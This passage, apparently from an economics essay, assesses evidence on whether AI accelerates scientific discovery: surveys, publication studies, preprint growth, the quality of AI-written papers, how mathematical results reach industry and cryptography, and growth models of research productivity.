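The scientists in Google's sample reported spending nearly eight hours a week on physical experiments and data collection alone, so their research week was probably longer than 14.6 hours. Their true figure therefore probably lies between the figures in the first two rows of the table. The keener users in OpenAI's programme could plausibly have gained more.

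All these figures depend on scientists' guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville said that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are even worse (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*). Scientists may also count time saved on tasks they would never have done without AI.

### What scientists expect

OpenAI asked the scientists how long an important discovery in their field would take with AI if it would take ten years without it. Of the 250 who answered, 97.6% expected it sooner, and 72% expected it at least three years sooner.

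The size of the expected gain is more informative than the 97.6%. Half of the respondents expected the discovery to take four to seven years, a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.5 times. About 22% expected it to take three years or less, a speed-up of at least 3.3 times. So even among scientists who had sought out AI, most expected far less than the tenfold acceleration that Amodei forecast for biology. The answers also varied by field, in line with the arguments about checking. In mathematics and statistics, 31% expected the discovery within three years, compared with 28% in computer science and 10% in engineering.

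The survey took place before some of the most striking results of 2026, including the October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the scientists might give higher figures now. More than half of them (51.8%) said that a shortage of time or staff limited their work, and 43.8% said that a shortage of money did. AI can relieve a shortage of time or staff more easily than a shortage of money.

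### Papers written

Studies of publications don't rely on scientists' impressions. The largest is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI. The model identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total, and its classifications mostly matched those of human experts who labelled a sample of the papers.

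Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first research project after an average of 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for those who did not.

"AI" in this study mostly means older techniques, such as a neural network trained to recognise tumours in scans. Most of the period it covers came before ChatGPT. The classifier looked for AI in a paper's title and abstract, so it would probably miss a paper by a biologist who used a chatbot only to write text or code. Hao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the most recent papers, but described that evidence as preliminary. The study is therefore better evidence about specialised AI tools than about the language models that solved problems in mathematics.

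### Why AI users differ from other scientists

These scientists might have published more than others even without AI, because people who adopt a new tool early often have more money, better data, more students and colleagues who can program. So we can't conclude that AI tripled their output.

The method of counting AI users could add to this. If a scientist counts as an AI user after publishing one paper that uses AI, people who publish a lot have more chances to qualify. Suppose AI has no effect on output and every paper has a 0.75% chance of using it. A scientist with three papers has a 2% chance of counting as a user, and one with 30 papers has a 20% chance. In a field with equal numbers of each, AI users would average 27 papers and everyone else 15, so AI users would appear 1.8 times as productive.

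Hao and colleagues tried to address this by comparing scientists who had been in similar positions early in their careers. AI users still published more, and they concluded that AI itself contributes to the advantage. The comparison accounts for differences that were already visible at that stage, but not for later ones, such as one scientist winning a large grant and using part of it to hire a machine learning specialist. Innovation Growth Lab's study of AlphaFold users had the same weakness.

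*AI and the Research Team* (2026), by the Stellenbosch University economist Johan Fourie, uses data on 2,279 heads of research groups and 36,186 of their preprints. Fourie used abstracts written before 2020 to score how physical each person's work was, from laboratory and clinical studies at one end to theory and simulation at the other. If AI mostly speeds up work at a computer, people at the theoretical end should have pulled ahead of others in their field as AI improved. This comparison is fairer than one between AI users and non-users, because people's choice of work before 2020 could not have depended on whether they later took up AI.

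Fourie found no detectable difference in the number of papers or co-authors up to the end of 2025, and a provisional extension to June 2026 gave the same result. Fourie thinks it is too early to see an effect. Papers appear months or years after the work begins. In Anthropic's early-2026 survey of quantitative social scientists, only 20% regularly used coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs), and most of the growth in use had come since late December 2025. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Still, it suggests that much of the threefold gap in Hao's data comes from differences in who adopts AI.

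### A narrower range of topics

Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. They used a program that maps each paper's text to a point in an abstract space, placing papers on similar subjects close together. Batches of AI papers were spread 4.63% less widely than batches of other papers, and the same pattern appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI work was also associated with 22% less engagement between scientists.

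Fewer than one in a hundred papers were AI papers, so science as a whole cannot have narrowed by anything like 4.63%. The finding is more useful as a warning of what could happen if most research relied on AI. Hao and colleagues looked for explanations and found that scientists used AI most where data were plentiful, which tends to be in established areas. The original importance of a topic and the priorities of funders had almost no connection with where scientists used AI.

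The Google survey found something similar among current users. More than 60% of the scientists said AI had broadened their research or made it more ambitious, but nearly half said it encouraged them to choose safer, more incremental projects. Fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take on risky ones. The same person can experience both effects. AI makes it easier to borrow a method from another field, but it also makes projects with good data and clear tests much quicker to finish than others, which gives a scientist who needs results before the next grant application a reason to choose them.

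If AI pulls researchers strongly toward topics with plenty of data, the effect will be greatest on discoveries that open new fields, because nobody has collected much data on those yet. AI could then raise the number of papers in every year that economists can observe and still lower the number of new fields twenty years later.

### The flood of preprints

The number of papers has grown quickly since language models became good at writing them. The preprint server arXiv, where most physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their work, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly double the number two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv said its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October, it limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap.

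Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions had risen anyway, to 42,152 in October. A limit on each person does little if most of the growth comes from more people submitting, or if co-authors take turns as the submitter.

Some of these papers contain important results, including many of the year's advances in mathematics. But it is implausible that researchers doubled their rate of discovery in two years across all the fields that use arXiv. Papers have become much easier to write, so a paper is now weaker evidence of how much work or thought went into it. Economists who use paper counts to measure research output will have to allow for this from about 2023 onwards.

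### How good AI-written papers are

The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich used language models to produce complete economics papers without human help. The models chose a question about a policy's effects, found data, analysed it and wrote the paper. In the project's own tournament, in which another language model judged papers in pairs, human-written papers from two leading journals in the field beat the AI papers 83% of the time.

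Li (2026), in *The Ideation Bottleneck*, tried to find out why by scoring ideas and execution separately in 912 of the AI papers and 41 of the human ones. A language model first condensed each paper's abstract and introduction into 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, trained on thousands of past publication decisions, then estimated the probability that the idea was exceptional. The estimates averaged 47.1% for the human papers and 16.5% for the AI papers. Another model read each full paper and scored its execution out of five. The human papers averaged 4.38 and the AI papers 3.84.

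Li divided each gap by the typical spread of the scores, because the two gaps were measured on different scales. The gap was then 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution. Li's main result is that ideas make up about 71% of the combined gap (2.23 ÷ 3.13). The AI papers did about as well as the human ones at testing whether their results held up under different assumptions, and did worst at explaining why an effect occurred.

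The AI papers also resembled one another. About 74% of them used difference-in-differences, versus 24% of the human papers. This method compares how an outcome changed in a place that adopted a policy with how it changed in a place that did not. Li points out that the Zurich system searches for policy changes that suit this method, so some of the similarity comes from the system's design.

The comparison puts the AI papers at a disadvantage because it includes everything in the Zurich collection but only human papers accepted by journals that reject most submissions. A fairer benchmark would include the papers that those journals turned down. No economist read the papers for the study, and the judges learned what a good idea looks like from what prestigious journals had published. They would therefore naturally favour papers from such journals and might mark down an original idea of a kind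 those journals had never published. Polished abstracts probably also helped the human papers in the test of ideas, which relied on the authors' own framing.

Only seven of the 912 AI papers (0.8%) beat the median human paper on both ideas and execution. Seven strong papers could still be a good return if producing a paper costs almost nothing, but somebody has to find them among the other 905. An economist who spent two hours on each paper would need about 1,800 hours, close to a working year. Reliable AI judges could shorten the search, but the study did not test whether AI judges were reliable.

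Li's result agrees with what scientists said about their own work. They told Anthropic's researchers that ideas and hypotheses mattered most for research results. It is also consistent with OpenAI's study, in which few of the scientists asked ChatGPT to do a whole project. Li's result conflicts in part with events in mathematics, where AI systems found arguments that experts had missed for decades. But in most of those cases people had already chosen the question, whereas the Zurich system had to choose its own.

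### A withdrawn study of discoveries

In November 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper that seemed to measure discoveries directly. It described how a large American company had given an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists, team by team in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, which led the company to file more patents and develop more products.

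In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be removed from public discussion. arXiv then withdrew it. Economists and journalists had cited the paper widely because its design was close to ideal. Giving researchers access in random order avoids bias from who chooses to adopt AI, and new materials and patents are closer to discoveries than hours or papers are.

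The 44% figure is not usable as evidence, even with a caveat, because there is no reason to believe that it describes any real laboratory. Later articles and forecasts that took the number from the paper are not evidence for it either. The withdrawal leaves no credible published experiment of this kind, but it does not show that AI fails to help materials scientists.

### Why time and papers can rise without more discoveries

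Saving scientists time leads to more discoveries only if they spend it on whatever is limiting their research. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) considers an extreme case in which AI could do nearly every scientific task at a computer better and more cheaply than people. Scientists would still have to choose what to pursue, get access to laboratories and materials, and validate the results. They could therefore truthfully report saving a lot of time without making many more discoveries.

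AI may also be poor at choosing which ideas to pursue. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. They invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They argue that claims about AI speeding up discovery have run ahead of the evidence from working scientists. A model that rarely rejects ideas is more likely to lengthen a backlog of them than to shorten it.

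Paper counts have a different weakness, which is that they give minor and important papers equal weight. Suppose scientists in some field write 1,000 papers a year, and 10 of them are important enough to change how others work. If AI helps them write 2,000 papers, 12 of them important, the paper count doubles but the number of important papers rises by only a fifth. Their colleagues also have to search through twice as many papers to find the important ones. Counting citations doesn't solve this, because the extra 1,000 papers also cite other work, which raises the total number of citations whether or not anyone has learned more.

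Scientists have an incentive to write the extra papers. Aiken argues that universities and funders reward speed and volume, which makes AI attractive regardless of its effect on rigour. In a 2025 survey that Aiken cites, only 22% of American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. Many will use it anyway, because their colleagues do and committees compare publication lists.

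AI may also be weakening journals' ability to filter out weak papers. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, which worried Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, because many journals restrict or forbid it. Acceptance by a journal could become a less reliable sign of quality just as submissions rise.

### What a good measure would need

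A good measure would be based on results that people value for their own sake, with the criteria set before anyone sees the outcome. Mathematics comes closest, since djbinder could count solutions to a list of well-known problems. The protein-structure contest provided a similar measure for AlphaFold. Engineers could track the efficiency of solar cells or the energy batteries store per kilogram, and medical researchers could track survival. In fields without such a number, specialists could grade a random sample of results several years later, without knowing which ones involved AI. This is slow and costly, which helps explain why researchers count papers instead.

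The measure would also have to include all the inputs to research, including the time scientists spend checking AI output, the cost of computing, and the time referees spend reading the extra submissions. Economists would have to compare the result with what would have happened without AI, not just with the year before, because research productivity had been falling for decades before language models appeared.

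The best comparison would come from giving AI to some scientists and not others at random. OpenAI is in a good position to do this. It planned to open applications for 50,000 more free places in its programme on 23 November and to award them first come, first served. If it had drawn lots instead, researchers could have compared the winners with the losers, who would have been just as keen on AI. The losers could still have bought access or used a rival's model, which would have made the measured effect smaller than the real one.

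Such a trial would have to be large, because important discoveries are rare. Suppose 5% of scientists make one in a given year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, researchers would need about 435 people in each group. To detect a rise to 6%, a gain of a fifth, they would need about 8,200 in each group. OpenAI's programme already has 20,000 members, so a trial of either size is feasible, and a longer trial would need fewer people.

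Even a trial of that size would measure the wrong thing if scientists compete for the same discoveries. Suppose two laboratories are trying to identify the same gene, and the one with AI finds it six months before the other would have. The trial would count the whole discovery as a gain from AI, although the field gained only six months. To measure the gain for a field, researchers would have to give AI to some whole fields before others and compare how fast each moved, or compare fields by how well AI tools suit them, as Hill and Stein did with proteins whose structures AlphaFold had made available.

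## How mathematical results reach other fields and the economy

New mathematics has usually taken decades to find a use outside mathematics. AI could shorten this delay by helping people find and apply theorems, or by proving a theorem when someone needs it. Past delays give an idea of how much time could be saved.

### Distance and delay

*The dual frontier* (2017), by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, used citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research papers to measure how far papers are from inventions. A paper that a patent cites directly is one step away. A paper is two steps away if no patent cites it but a one-step paper does, and so on. Four fifths of the papers with any citations were linked to a patent by some chain, typically two to four steps long. Nanotechnology papers averaged about two steps, while mathematics papers were the farthest away, averaging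 about five.

Using the same measure of distance, Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents close to science were more novel than other patents and more likely to be either very valuable or nearly worthless. Because mathematics is so far from patents, the papers next to these patents mostly come from other fields that have already taken up the mathematics.

Research also takes a long time to raise productivity. *Fundamental stocks of knowledge and productivity growth* (Adams, 1990) compared the growth of academic research with productivity in American manufacturing from 1949 to 1983. Science took about 20 years to raise productivity in the industries that used it directly, and about 30 years when it reached an industry through other industries. Engineering and computer science took about 10 years.

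Citations show how much of this time passes within research. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, found that universities and firms most often cite a paper about three years after it appears. The average lag is longer because scientists keep citing some papers for decades. Adams and Clemmons (2013), in a later article with the same main title, put the average at six years. They found longer lags for complex papers and older lines of research, both of which are common in mathematics.

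If a theorem is five citations from a patent and each citation comes six years after the work it cites, the patent comes 30 years after the theorem. This figure is rough because the shortest chain is not always the quickest. Citation chains also miss much of the influence of mathematics. Nobody can patent a theorem as such, and engineers mostly get their mathematics from textbooks and software, a route that patent citations don't record.

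Each citation in the chain also requires someone to come across a result, understand it and see how to use it. This is hardest when the result comes from another field. Adams (2005) reports in *The Contribution of Science and Technology to Production*, a summary of his research, that scientists are 10 to 100 times as likely to cite a paper from their own field as one from another. A language model is trained on papers from every field, so it could help most here. If it halved every wait, the 30-year chain would shrink to 15 years. It would do less to shorten the part of Adams's 20 years in which companies develop products and build factories.

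### Theorems that waited

In 1917 the mathematician Johann Radon showed how to reconstruct the inside of an object from totals measured along straight lines through it. The amount an X-ray beam weakens as it crosses the body gives one such total. The physicist Allan Cormack needed to solve the same reconstruction problem in the 1950s and, unaware of Radon's solution, worked it out again. He published it in 1963 and 1964. In 1971 doctors scanned the first patient with a CT scanner that the engineer Godfrey Hounsfield had built.

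The CT scanner arrived 54 years after Radon published his theorem in 1917, but his paper did little to bring it about. Cormack re-derived the mathematics before he found Radon's paper, and Hounsfield needed computers and good X-ray detectors. An AI system that had read the paper could have saved Cormack some work, but Hounsfield would still have needed the computers and detectors.

Results in number theory can take centuries to find a practical use. Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders in 1763, and in 1940 the English mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a military use for number theory. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used Euler's theorem in RSA, an encryption method that later protected much of the traffic on the internet.

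Other mathematics was useful at once because someone developed it for a specific purpose. *What the Scientific Revolution Can Teach Us About the AI Revolution* gives the examples of calculus, which Newton developed to describe motion, and Fourier's series, which he developed to solve the equation for heat flow. Such mathematics can also be useful for many other purposes, as when physicists and engineers later applied Fourier's method to waves, optics and communications.

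Famous cases show that pure mathematics can become valuable after a very long time, but they are a biased sample for judging how often this happens, because few people write about theorems that nobody used.

### The Soviet mathematicians

Soviet and Western mathematicians had little contact and rarely collaborated before the Soviet Union collapsed, according to Harvard's *After the Cold War*. From 1992, many Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and a large number settled in the United States, which gave American mathematics a lot of new talent at once.

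After the Soviet Union collapsed, some of its mathematicians moved to the United States. The two countries had specialised in different branches of mathematics, so *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compares Americans whose work overlapped with the newcomers' to Americans whose work did not. Those with overlapping work became less productive. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write a paper of exceptional influence.

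American mathematicians' total output shrank after Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States, and the newcomers' papers made up the difference. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés had greatly increased the total output of American mathematics. The likely reason is that universities had a limited number of posts and journals had limited space, so the newcomers competed with Americans for the same places.

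AI could displace mathematicians in a similar way. Mathematicians can read only so many papers, and a machine's proof may take attention or a career away from someone who was close to the same result. But AI adds to the total supply of mathematical work and does not need a university post, whereas the emigration only moved mathematicians from one country to another. The number of famous problems solved in 2026 is also far too large for AI to have only displaced human work.

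The study counted papers and citations, so it is good evidence about competition among mathematicians, but it cannot show whether other fields or industries gained from the newcomers' mathematics. It is therefore weak evidence about economic growth.

### What the October results are good for

Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results, but he thought that asking for one so soon misunderstood mathematics. In his view, mathematical progress "eventually pulls the rest of science and technology and human civilization with it". The history of calculus and number theory supports him on mathematics as a whole, but it is little help in predicting which results will matter, or whether they will take five years or a hundred to do so.

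Some of the results would be useful because they rule things out. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, no fast method can guarantee an answer even slightly better than a standard technique already gives. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them, for which a method from 1995 always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. Aaronson quotes Moshkovitz as saying that the release also proves directly that this is the best guarantee a fast method can give. Unless P equals NP, programmers can therefore stop looking for a better guarantee that covers every network and look instead for methods that do well on the networks they have. The gain is modest, because many specialists already believed the conjecture.

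VP ≠ VNP rules out a fast circuit for the permanent, though the bounds in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) leave open whether the work needed to compute it grows exponentially. The theorem changes little in practice because no one knew of a fast method.

Other results show that something exists without giving a practical way to build it. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation quickly if it could consult the right "oracle", an imaginary device that instantly answers a certain kind of question. OpenAI's model proved that it could. Aaronson says the result could bear on several problems in quantum computing if someone found an efficient way to construct the oracle, which the proof does not provide. The Navier–Stokes proof and the linear-time algorithm for spanning trees have not given engineers a noticeably faster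 calculation either.

### Presearch and mathematics on demand

Gans, the economist who described the bookends, questions whether mathematicians need to prove theorems so far ahead of their use. He calls this work "presearch". A mathematician's conjecture is partly a guess about what will be useful, and proving it makes the result available to whoever needs it later. Most such knowledge is never useful, but Gans argues in *What will AI do to (p)research?* that producing it in advance made sense because doing research cost far more than looking up an answer.

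AI could reverse that. In the same post, Gans describes asking OpenAI's o1-pro model to turn an old idea about time travel and financial markets into an economic model. It produced the model and a proof in five minutes, and he had a draft paper in about an hour. *Economics Letters*, a journal for short papers, accepted it after one round of review. This was a weak test because the topic was easy and not very serious. After OpenAI's October release, Gans suggested that people could now get proofs "just in time" in the same way.

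Suppose someone will eventually need exactly one of 100 unproven conjectures, but nobody knows which. A mathematician takes two years to prove one, at a cost of $200,000. Assume AI takes three days and costs $2,000. That cost is a cautious assumption for a problem the AI can solve, because thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that the computing for all ten of its August results would have cost roughly $2,000 in total.

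| | Prove all 100 in advance | Prove the one needed | Wait if nobody proved it in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | $20 million | $200,000 | 2 years |
| AI | $200,000 | $2,000 | 3 days |

If mathematicians write the proofs, proving all 100 results in advance is worthwhile only if a two-year delay would cost the user more than $19.8 million. With AI, it is worthwhile only if a three-day delay would cost more than $198,000. Few users would lose that much in three days, so it would usually be better to wait until a proof is needed. Proving all 100 would also be cheap by then, though, and the time people spend reading the 99 unneeded proofs might be a bigger drawback than the expense.

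An engineer might monitor a battery pack with a row of temperature sensors along a 2-metre cooling plate. Her software estimates the temperature between two sensors by drawing a straight line between their readings. She knows from tests that the second derivative of the temperature, which measures how sharply its curve bends, never exceeds 400 °C per square metre. The error of the estimate is then at most *Kh*²/8, where *K* is that limit and *h* is the spacing between sensors. With sensors 10 cm apart, the error is at most 400 × 0.01 ÷ 8 = 0.5 °C, which is the largest error she can allow.

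If one sensor fails, the gap becomes 20 cm and the possible error rises fourfold to 2 °C. She could keep the error to 0.5 °C by spacing the sensors 5 cm apart, but that would take 41 sensors instead of 21, so she asks an AI system for a better way to estimate the missing temperature. It suggests fitting a cubic curve through the two working sensors on each side of the failed one, and proves that the error is at most *Mh*⁴/6, where *h* is the sensor spacing and *M* is a limit on the temperature's fourth derivative. If her tests show that *M* is 30,000 °C per metre to the fourth power, the error is again at most 0.5 °C. She can then keep the 10 cm spacing, perhaps with a spare sensor or two near the ends. At $2 a sensor, that saves almost $400,000 over 10,000 packs.

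A specialist in numerical methods would have known this formula. But a real cooling plate may have curved channels and sensors at irregular intervals, and probably nobody has proved an error limit for that exact layout, because nobody else needed one. Mathematicians could not have proved every such theorem in advance. An AI system could prove the one for this plate in a day and write the proof in Lean.

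The theorem lets the engineer use fewer sensors and perhaps fewer prototypes, but she still has to check whether its assumptions hold. If a cell short-circuits and heats a patch 2 cm wide, the temperature curve bends far more sharply than her limits allow, and the theorem no longer applies. The sensors are there to detect this kind of emergency, so she would have to overheat some cells and see what the sensors record. Those safety tests would take as long as they do now.

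On-demand mathematics also works only for people who know what to ask. The engineer could write down her problem only because mathematicians had already invented derivatives. Einstein could use the geometry of curved spaces because Riemann had developed it 60 years earlier, and it is unclear whether Einstein would have known to ask for it if it hadn't existed. Gans accepts that some presearch will remain worth doing. His argument is stronger for individual theorems than for the concepts used to state them.

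### Cryptography

A mathematical discovery can affect cryptography within days, because the safety of an encrypted message depends on how hard some mathematical problem is. An RSA key contains the product of two large primes. Anyone can use this number to encrypt a message, but a person who worked out the two primes could read the messages and forge the owner's signature. Longer numbers are harder to factor, and a number 1,024 bits long has about 309 decimal digits.

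From 2020 until September 2026, the longest RSA challenge number publicly factored had 829 bits. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with an AI agent on 3 September, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude on 19 September. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of datacentre chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. Both records came from better use of existing software, so they are evidence of AI's skill at programming, not of the use of a new theorem.

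In November, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA, one of them in how it protects digital signatures. Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026) reports that AI agents found them within weeks, with guidance from human experts. More than a decade ago, American government standards ruled out new signatures with keys this short, so the danger is mostly to old equipment and neglected systems.

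A mathematical discovery that weakens encryption imposes costs first. Suppose a manufacturer has 50,000 old devices in use. It can update 45,000 of them remotely for $1 each, but has to send a technician to the other 5,000 at $200 a visit. The update costs about $1.05 million, 96% of it for the visits, and the devices then work just as they did before. New keys also cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

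The benefit of the update is the theft and fraud it prevents, which depends on whether defenders learn of the weakness before criminals do. Security researchers often warn the affected companies privately and publish later. That is harder if an AI company releases hundreds of results on the same day, or if many people can find the same weakness with a public model. Public models also shorten the time for which keeping a weakness secret protects users.

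The replacements for RSA also depend on mathematics. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST adopted new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Most of these standards rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Axios lists lattice cryptography among the areas in which Astra produced new results. A proof that the lattice problems are hard would make the new standards more trustworthy. A much faster way to solve them would force companies to start a second replacement before they had finished the first.

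### Combining distant ideas

AI might also speed up the transfer of results by connecting fields that seldom read each other's papers. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a conference shortly before Astra's release in September that much of science is engineering plus mathematics, and that within 12 months models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists" in key fields. Schwartz's Claude found links between particle physics, ecology and genetics, which shows that models can spot a mathematical form shared by different fields. Whether companies would want to pursue such links depends partly on competition.

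*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents an economic model in which firms invent things by combining two existing ideas and choose how distant those ideas are. Combinations of distant ideas succeed less often but add more to knowledge and earn larger profits. A successful firm has a monopoly until another firm's invention replaces its own.

In the model, AI does a share of the research tasks and helps most with distant combinations. In the main example, one more unit of distance cuts the chance of success by 63% without AI, but by only 32% when AI does 80% of the tasks. This encourages firms to try more distant combinations.

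But AI also helps inventors' rivals. In the model, a monopoly is worth its yearly profit divided by (*r* + *H*), where *r* is the interest rate and *H* is the rate at which new inventions arrive. With a profit of $1 million a year and an interest rate of 5%, the monopoly is worth $6.7 million if rivals replace an invention once every ten years on average (*H* = 0.1), but only $2.2 million if they replace it every two and a half years (*H* = 0.4). A distant combination lowers the value of its inventor's monopoly further, because it gives rivals more opportunities to build on.

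In the main example, firms choose more distant combinations as AI takes over more of the work, until it does about 80% of the tasks. After that they move back towards safer ones, though knowledge growth keeps speeding up because inventions arrive more often. In a second example, distant inventions are more valuable and open up more opportunities, and extra firms get in each other's way less. Firms then start moving back towards safer combinations when AI does only about 25% of the tasks, and knowledge growth begins to slow at about 70%.

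The retreat from distant combinations depends on the assumption that distant inventions help rivals more than ordinary ones do. If all inventions opened up equal opportunities, more automation would always lead firms to choose more distant combinations. Bazzichi and colleagues also find that firms are too cautious from society's point of view whenever a single invention raises the stock of knowledge by less than about 172%, which should cover almost any real invention. This is because firms bear the risk of a bold project but do not collect the benefits of later inventions that build on it. The simulations suggest that longer-lasting patents might encourage bolder research.

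Gans, in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, finds nearly the opposite pattern with a different model. In that model, moderately capable AI makes research less ambitious because scientists choose questions within its range, and only very capable AI clearly leads them to more novel work. The results differ because Gans's scientists respond to what AI can do, while the firms in *Bridging Distant Ideas* also respond to competition. Neither model has yet been tested directly against data. Evidence on which subjects scientists choose, such as the narrower range that Hao and colleagues found in AI papers, cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

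Unlike the firms in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, mathematicians get credit for a theorem but no monopoly on it, and OpenAI published its October proofs for anyone to use. The threat of replacement would therefore discourage a company from developing a risky product from a distant theorem more than it would discourage anyone from proving the theorem.

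## How faster research raises economic growth in theory

Economies grow partly because people get more machines, but over the long run mostly because people find better ways of doing things. A new battery recipe may take years to discover, but afterwards ten thousand factories can use it as easily as one. Economists measure the combined effect of such ideas by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amount of labour and capital does not explain. To estimate how faster research would affect growth, they need a formula that links research effort to TFP.

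### The idea production function

The usual formula gives the yearly growth rate of technology:

growth of technology = *a* × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *S* is research effort, such as the number of researchers; *A* is the level of technology, usually TFP; and *a* is a constant that sets how productive research is. Benjamin Jones's formula for a single field has the same form, but it separates the research tasks that *S* combines.

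The exponent λ sets how much extra research effort raises growth. If λ is 0.75, doubling the effort multiplies growth by only 2^0.75, or 1.68, because some of the new researchers pursue discoveries that others would have made anyway. The exponent β sets how much harder research becomes as technology advances. If β is 2.4, the same effort produces less than a fifth as much growth once technology has doubled (2^−2.4 is 0.19).

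Suppose research effort grows 4% a year, which with these exponents roughly fits the United States over the past century. *S*^λ then grows 0.75 × 4 = 3% a year. Growth stays steady only if *A*^β also grows 3% a year, so technology grows 3 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year. At that pace technology doubles in about 55 years, and effort has to grow about ninefold in that time to maintain the pace. If effort stopped growing, the growth rate would halve within 33 years.

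The number of human researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, so in models of this kind long-run growth depends on population growth. AI would matter because it could keep research effort growing when the population does not.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In 1990 the economist Paul Romer published a model in which β is zero, so a fixed number of researchers produces the same growth rate forever, and more researchers produce faster growth. But growth did not rise over the following decades, even though research effort did.

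In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied a range of industries, products and firms, and found research effort rising and research productivity falling sharply everywhere they looked. In their best-known example, keeping up the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

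Ideas get harder to find much faster in some fields than in others. If chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, each doubling required about 16% more researchers than the last. In the whole economy, with the exponents above, each doubling of technology requires about nine times as much research effort as the last. The faster progress from a burst of extra research could therefore last a long time in a field like chips, but would fade much sooner if the burst were spread over the whole economy.

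Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute how Bloom and colleagues interpret the evidence. Slow growth shows that ideas are scarce only if ideas turn into growth at a constant rate. Fort and colleagues separately examined how research produces ideas and how ideas produce growth, using Census Bureau records on all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021 and counting patents as ideas.

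Patents per dollar of research spending, after inflation, rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among firms listed on the stock market, so a study limited to those firms would miss the rise. Extra spending also seemed to yield more patents than before, as a firm that spent 10% more on research got about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.7% more by the mid-2010s. The link between a firm's patents and the growth of its sales per worker held steady. Growth fell only in the part that patents could not account for.

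Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents are an imperfect count of ideas, and the ideas that matter most for growth may be ones that firms never patent. But if Fort and colleagues are right, β partly measures something other than the difficulty of research, such as regulation, weaker competition or fewer benefits from other firms' ideas. That would be good news in the long run, because governments can change regulations but can't replace easy discoveries that have already been made. It would not by itself make AI's effect on growth larger. In the same Census data, research spending tripled while growth stayed flat, so ideas from AI would face the same drag, whatever its cause.

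### What a one-off speed-up does

Suppose AI immediately doubles research effort, which then continues to grow 4% a year. Technology growth jumps from 1.25% to 2.1% a year. Because technology is then more advanced than it would have been, each further advance is harder, and growth gradually falls back to 1.25%. In the long run, the level of technology is 24% higher than it would have been without the doubling (2^(0.75/2.4) is 1.24).

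Economists call this a level effect, because the economy becomes permanently larger but does not grow permanently faster. A growth effect, meaning a permanently higher growth rate, requires effort to grow faster. If effort grew 8% a year instead of 4%, technology would grow 2.5% a year for as long as that lasted.

The table compares the doubling with a 16-fold rise, the top figure in Anthropic's scenarios for fields without physical work. "Technology" means the level of technology relative to what it would have been without the speed-up.

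| Years after the speed-up | Growth, effort doubled | Technology | Growth, effort up 16-fold | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 1.00 | 10% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 1.07 | 3.6% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.6% | 1.12 | 2.4% | 1.81 |
| 50 | 1.4% | 1.19 | 1.6% | 2.17 |
| In the end | 1.25% | 1.24 | 1.25% | 2.38 |

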